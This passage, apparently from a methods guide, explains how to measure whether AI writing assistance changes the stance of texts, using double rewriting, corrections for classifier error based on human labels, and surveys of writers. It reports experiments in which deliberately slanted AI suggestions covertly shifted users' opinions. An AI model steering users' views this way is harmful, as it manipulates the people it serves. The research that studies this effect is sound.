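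Some objections also remained but were worded differently. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The first report said that delivering the technology would not prove that the project had met its objectives. With the added instruction, the report said that assessors should consider operational improvements as well as delivery. The second wording sounds positive and contains no obvious hedge, but it addresses the same objection, so a count of hedges would show the instruction as successful even though the objection remained.

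### Rewriting twice

Grok 4.7 could delete qualifications while leaving the rest of the text almost untouched, but most changes are harder to isolate. If a model rewrites a letter supporting the closure of Mill Street so that it opposes the closure, it will probably also correct the spelling and smooth the prose. The difference between the two letters' scores then combines the effects of these edits with the effect of changing sides.

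*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves a similar problem for reward models, which developers use to predict how highly people would rate a response when training chat assistants. To measure how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute such as positive sentiment, the method uses a language model to remove the attribute from a text and then put it back. It compares these two rewrites with each other, not with the original.

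Let R be the score, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of a text *y* with and without the attribute. For the n₁ texts that had the attribute originally, the estimated effect is

τ₁ = average of R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For the n₀ texts that lacked it, the estimate is

τ₀ = average of R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The overall effect is the weighted average (n₁τ₁ + n₀τ₀) / (n₁ + n₀). The rewriting model has processed every text in these formulas at least once, so both sides of each subtraction include its changes.

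Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to a consonant and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. When it changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

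Real reward models appeared to strongly favour long responses in ordinary comparisons, but double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect. Reber and colleagues conclude that this well-known "length bias" may be largely an artefact of the ordinary comparisons.

In a stance study, the attribute could be hedging or the side that a text takes, but it could not sensibly be assistant style as a whole. Much of what rewriting adds to a text is that style, so the subtraction would remove the effect that the researcher wanted to measure. A letter that a model has turned against the closure and then back in favour should have its old position and a new style. The difference between its score and that of the discarded original is therefore another estimate of the style effect. In the film review, this difference is the two points that came from correcting the errors.

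Double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute. Both conditions are doubtful when the attribute is stance.

The direction of a rewrite matters if a model writes one side more easily than the other, as GPT-5.4 seemed to when it wrote arguments about abandoning AI. Such a model may add concessions when it argues for one side but not the other, and those concessions would not cancel out. A researcher can check for this by counting hedges and concessions in the rewrites for each side.

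The second condition fails in the first section's example because assistant style made the scorer more likely to label an opinionated text neutral. In that example, removing the position from a text raises its chance of a neutral label by 85 percentage points in the writer's own style (from 5% to 90%) and by 70 points in assistant style (from 20% to 90%). Double rewriting would give the 70-point figure, which is right for assisted essays but too low for unassisted ones.

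A second rewrite also gives the model another chance to change the text. Liao and colleagues found little further damage when a model only polished a paragraph three times. Even after the third round, no more than 2% of the authors' claims had disappeared. When the model instead reviewed and revised its own text in each round, the share of lost claims rose from 7–9% after the first round to 24–30% after the third. Turning a letter against the closure and back again changes it much more than polishing does, so human readers still need to compare the final version with the original.

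## Human labels and writers' own answers as checks

The rewriting designs all need human readers to confirm that an altered text still takes the same position. Researchers can also have those readers label a sample of the experiment's own texts. The labels show how often the scorer is wrong in each group, so researchers can correct its results. The writers can give their own opinion in a survey, where no assistant rewords the answer.

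### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A scorer can be highly accurate overall and still distort a comparison. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, give the example of Perspective, a widely used program for detecting toxic comments. On comments from news sites, it agreed with human labels 92% of the time, but it wrongly called comments toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Although the correlation between these errors and disclosure was only 0.12, using Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of "likes" on toxicity that was not detectable with the human labels.

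The same thing can happen in an experiment on writing assistance. The hypothetical scorer in the first section correctly scored 94% of unassisted texts and 82% of assisted ones, so its accuracy would be 88% on a validation sample with equal numbers of each. A scorer with the same error rates in both groups could also be 88% accurate, and it would create no false shift.

A mixed sample also spoils the first section's correction, (measured share − *e*) / (*c* − *e*), where *c* and *e* are the shares of neutral and of opinionated texts that the scorer calls neutral. In the mixed sample, *c* is 90% and *e* is 12.5%:

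| Error rates used | Unassisted | Assisted | Apparent effect of AI help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (uncorrected) | 22% | 34% | 12 points |
| From a mixed sample | (0.22 − 0.125) / 0.775 = 12% | (0.34 − 0.125) / 0.775 = 28% | About 15 points |
| From separate samples | (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20% | (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 20% | None |

The researcher therefore needs a random sample from each group. Labellers should get the two samples shuffled together, without being told which texts are AI-assisted, so that their expectations about AI writing don't influence the labels.

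An overall figure can also hide poor performance on neutral texts. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Oded (2026) developed a method for labelling Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined, then tried it on posts about Donald Trump. The F1 scores were 0.72 and 0.78 for the two sides but only 0.32 for "undefined". The average weighted by number of texts is just over 0.7, which looks tolerable. The undefined texts came from another platform and another topic, so this was an unusual test of neutrality. Oded mainly wanted to tell the two sides apart, and the method did that reasonably well, but it would be a poor choice for testing whether AI help makes texts more neutral.

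Researchers rarely correct their results for a text classifier's errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one made this correction.

### What a small sample does to the correction

Suppose readers label 50 of the 1,000 assisted texts and find that 40 take a side. On average, the scorer will have called 8 of those 40 neutral, but about one time in six, the sample will contain five or fewer such errors. With five, the estimate of *e* is 12.5%, and the corrected share of neutral texts is 28% when it should be 20%. The formula also divides by *c* − *e*, so errors in the estimates distort the corrected share more when the scorer is bad at telling neutral texts from opinionated ones.

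Differential error is also hard to detect in a small sample. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend testing whether the study's other variables, in this case AI help, still predict the machine's label once the human label is known. With 160 opinionated texts from each group, the scorer would typically mislabel 8 unassisted texts and 32 assisted ones, a difference clearly larger than chance would explain. With 40 from each group, the counts would be 2 and 8, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09. A researcher might then conclude that the error rates were equal, even though one was four times the other.

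### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a more general correction, which they call design-based supervised learning. It works as follows:

1. A machine labels every text.
2. The researcher picks some texts at random for experts to label, and records each text's chance of selection, *q*.
3. A model trained on the expert-labelled texts predicts the expert's label from the machine's label and other facts, such as whether the writer had AI help. Call the prediction *g*. The researchers divide the data so that the model never makes a prediction for a text it was trained on.
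4. Each text that the experts labelled gets the corrected score g + (h − g)/q, where *h* is the expert's label. Every other text keeps *g*.
5. The researcher analyses the corrected scores in the usual way, for instance by comparing averages or running a regression.

In the simplest version, *g* is just the machine's own label, with 1 for neutral and 0 for opinionated. Suppose experts label 200 of the 1,000 texts in each group. Then *q* is 0.2, and each disagreement between expert and machine counts five times, because each labelled text stands in for five. A typical sample gives these counts:

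| | Unassisted | Assisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts the machine labelled neutral, out of 1,000 | 220 | 340 |
| Opinionated texts wrongly labelled neutral, out of the 200 | 8 | 32 |
| Neutral texts the machine missed, out of the 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrected total | 220 − 40 + 20 = 200 | 340 − 160 + 20 = 200 |

Both groups come out at 20%. Only the averages are meaningful, and the corrected scores of single texts can look absurd. For example, an opinionated text that the machine labeled neutral gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4.

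The weighted disagreements add up, on average, to the machine's total error, whatever caused it. The machine can therefore be biased in any way, and differently in each group, without biasing the corrected result in a large sample, although poor scoring does make that result less precise.

The guarantee depends on how the researcher chose the texts for experts to label. Every text must have had a known chance of selection above zero, so the whole collection has to be available from the start. The chances can differ between texts, so a researcher could have experts label 40% of the texts that the machine called neutral and 10% of the rest, and weight the disagreements by 2.5 and 10. But if the experts skip long or confusing texts, the chances are no longer known. Labels from another collection, such as the model-written texts in IssueBench, don't qualify either.

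Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 data sets. In one, about misinformation, a language model agreed with the experts on 77.6% of texts. When they used only the model's labels, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. With 100 expert labels and the correction, the bias almost vanished and the intervals contained the true share in 96.2% of trials.

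Most of that improvement came from the expert labels. The typical error was 4.3 points with the correction, compared with 5.0 when the researchers used only the 100 expert labels. On toxicity, where the machine's labels were correct only 56.6% of the time, the figures were 4.9 and 5.0.

### Other corrections

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a closely related method that also makes no assumptions about the machine. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the version for estimating an average, which adds the average human-minus-machine difference on the labelled texts to the machine's average on the unlabelled ones. This version requires the labelled and unlabelled texts to be random draws from the same population, whereas Egami and colleagues allow unequal chances of selection.

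If the machine's predictions are poor, *Prediction-powered inference* can give wider confidence intervals than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose how much weight the predictions get. If the weight is zero, the result depends only on the human labels.

These are the 95% margins of error for the difference between the two groups in the first section's example, in percentage points. They assume 1,000 texts per group and a simple random sample for the human labels:

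| Human labels per group | Human labels alone | Formula with *c* and *e* | Machine labels plus differences | The same, with the best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11.1 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 200 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The formula does worse than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate error rates and ignores how many of those texts the humans called neutral. The uncorrected comparison is centred on a false effect of 12 points, although its margin is only 3.9 points. Even the best correction, with half of all the texts labelled by hand, could not reliably detect a real effect of three points.

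In small experiments, it is simpler to have people label all the text. TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to try human labels first and use a classifier only if they need one. The study of money and happiness had 100 essays, which a few people could read in days.

If a researcher also trains a classifier on the human labels, checking it on the same texts would make its errors look too rare, because a classifier usually does better on the texts it learned from than on new ones. Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a method for this situation in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* and report that it gives more precise results than setting aside part of the labelled data for training.

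TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead fit a statistical model of how the machine's label depends on the true label and other variables, together with the model of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A text without a human label enters the calculation once for each label it might truly have, weighted by that label's probability. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 73% accuracy labelled the outcome, and its errors were correlated with one of the predictors. If style affects stance scores, the errors are likewise correlated with a predictor, AI help. Of the three corrections compared in that simulation, only theirs converged on the true effect as the data grew, but it was much more precise than human labels alone only when the data set was large.

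This method needs a correct model of the machine's errors. If the model leaves out AI help, it has the same flaw as a mixed validation sample. Design-based supervised learning doesn't need a correct error model, so it is safer when the researcher controls which texts the experts label.

### When the labellers react to style too

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Egami and colleagues warn that their method can be sensitive to inaccurate expert labels, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues say theirs provisionally assumes that human annotators make no errors. Label errors are a concern for assisted text because readers of polished opinion paragraphs may have mistaken confidence for extremity.

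Suppose the labellers call 10% of the opinionated assisted texts neutral but make no mistakes on the unassisted ones. The corrected neutral shares will then approach 28% for assisted texts and 20% for unassisted ones. Labelling more texts only narrows the margin of error around that false eight-point gap. High agreement between labellers doesn't rule out this error, because they may all react to the same polish in the same way.

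One remedy is to have one person reduce each text to its bare claim and a second person label the claim without seeing the text. The invented paragraph about Park Road would become "The council should close Mill Street, despite the harm to Park Road and the shops." The person who writes the summary still sees the style and may drop or add a condition, so two people should summarize each text independently and compare the results. This method works well for establishing which side a text takes, but it loses most of the evidence of how firmly the text takes that side.

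It helps to ask labelers about direction and commitment separately, for example with the questions "Which way would this writer vote?" and "How sure does the writer sound?"

Dividing the neutral label also helps. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had people label sentences by whether they described social media as good for society, bad, both, or neither. Where several people labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84.1% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.76). The researchers later scored "both" and "neither" as zero, but a study of neutrality could keep them separate to see which one increases with AI help.

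Finally, a researcher can run a paraphrase control on the labellers themselves, by slipping in restyled texts whose positions are already known.

### Asking the writer what the text was meant to say

Only the writer knows what stance she meant to express. If she says she meant her letter to support the closure but the labellers call it neutral, either they misread it or it doesn't say what she intended. Labelling the bare claim as well can help decide which.

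A writer's answer about her stance is less useful if the researcher asks only after she has used the assistant. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had each written a post about social media with AI suggestions, and replayed a recording of the writing session during the interview. One had planned to write mostly about the positives, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed that the post had moved away from their original neutral stance and "was fine with it". Both might have said afterwards that the text expressed what they meant.

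Writers' memories of their earlier opinions are not a reliable substitute for asking them before the task. Jakesch and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had thought of social media before the task, and the AI suggestions had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. They had avoided asking beforehand because people who state an opinion may feel committed to it. A researcher could reduce that risk by asking some weeks earlier.

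A writer's earlier answer is also an imperfect check, because people change their minds even when writing without AI. The unassisted group should answer the same questions at the same times, to show how much change is normal.

### Attitudes that really moved

Researchers can also survey writers about their attitudes, which are separate from both the text and what the writers meant it to say. In two sets of experiments, these attitudes changed.

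Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges labelled all 9,223 sentences, and the writers answered a survey afterwards:

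| Measure | Effect of suggestions, compared with writing unaided |
| --- | --- |
| Opinion in the post, from −1 ("bad") to +1 ("good") | About 0.29 towards the model's side (d = 0.5) |
| Survey answer, positive suggestions | Towards "good" (d = 0.22) |
| Survey answer, negative suggestions | Towards "bad" (d = 0.19) |

In the survey, 45% of those who had seen positive suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

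Assistant style can't easily explain the shift in the posts, because the same model wrote both kinds of suggestion and the posts moved in opposite directions. A style effect that pushed every score the same way would cancel out when the two assisted groups are compared with each other, but their posts still differed by nearly 0.6 on the two-point scale. Researchers who study ordinary assistants could also compare two assisted groups.

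The posts moved more than the attitudes did, measured in standard deviations. Some writers probably accepted sentences they only partly agreed with. Posts by writers who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those who saw suggestions in favour of it ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, which had a weaker effect.

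The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants' attitudes moved from these earlier answers towards the model's side, except in the control group. Warning people about the model's bias made no difference.

In the first experiment, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so this group probably started out further from the model's position, which would make a shift towards it harder to see. This group's essays would be worth scoring separately because they contain no text copied from the assistant, so assistant style is unlikely to explain any shift in their stance scores.

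These experiments show that attitudes can shift, but not how often ordinary editing shifts them. The researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions and measured only short-term effects. Survey answers can also be wrong, for instance if people guess what the researchers hope to find. About 14% of participants in the social media experiment suspected that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Asking people whether the assistant influenced them can't replace measuring their attitudes, because most people don't notice the influence. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that roughly three quarters of people who received slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

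### Reading the text score and the survey together

A study that randomly assigns AI help and measures both stance scores and attitudes can have four outcomes:

| Stance score | Survey answer | What could explain it | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | Unchanged | The scorer reacted to style, or the texts now misstate the writers' views | Human labels for each group; what the writers meant to say |
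| Changed | Changed in the same direction | Attitudes moved and the texts followed, perhaps with a style effect on top | Whether the score still changes after correction |
| Unchanged | Changed | The texts didn't follow the attitudes, the scale was too coarse, or a style effect hid a real change of position | Human labels on a finer scale |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | AI help had little effect, or opposite changes cancelled out | Results for supporters and opponents separately |

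"Unchanged" should mean that the margin of error rules out any change large enough to matter. A small survey that finds no significant difference doesn't meet that standard.

When the stance score changes but the writers' own answers don't, human labels can show why. If the labellers find the same positions in both groups of texts, the scorer reacted to style. If they find different positions, the assistant changed what the texts say but not what the writers believe, so the writers are publishing views they don't hold.

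When stance scores and writers' survey answers both change, a real change of position is more plausible, but the scores may still be partly wrong. Suppose the measured share of neutral texts rises by 12 points and the share of writers who call themselves undecided rises by 4. The other eight points don't necessarily come from style. People who have made up their minds can still write balanced letters, so the two shares need not match even if the scorer makes no mistakes. Only labels for the texts themselves can show how much of the 12 points is scoring error.
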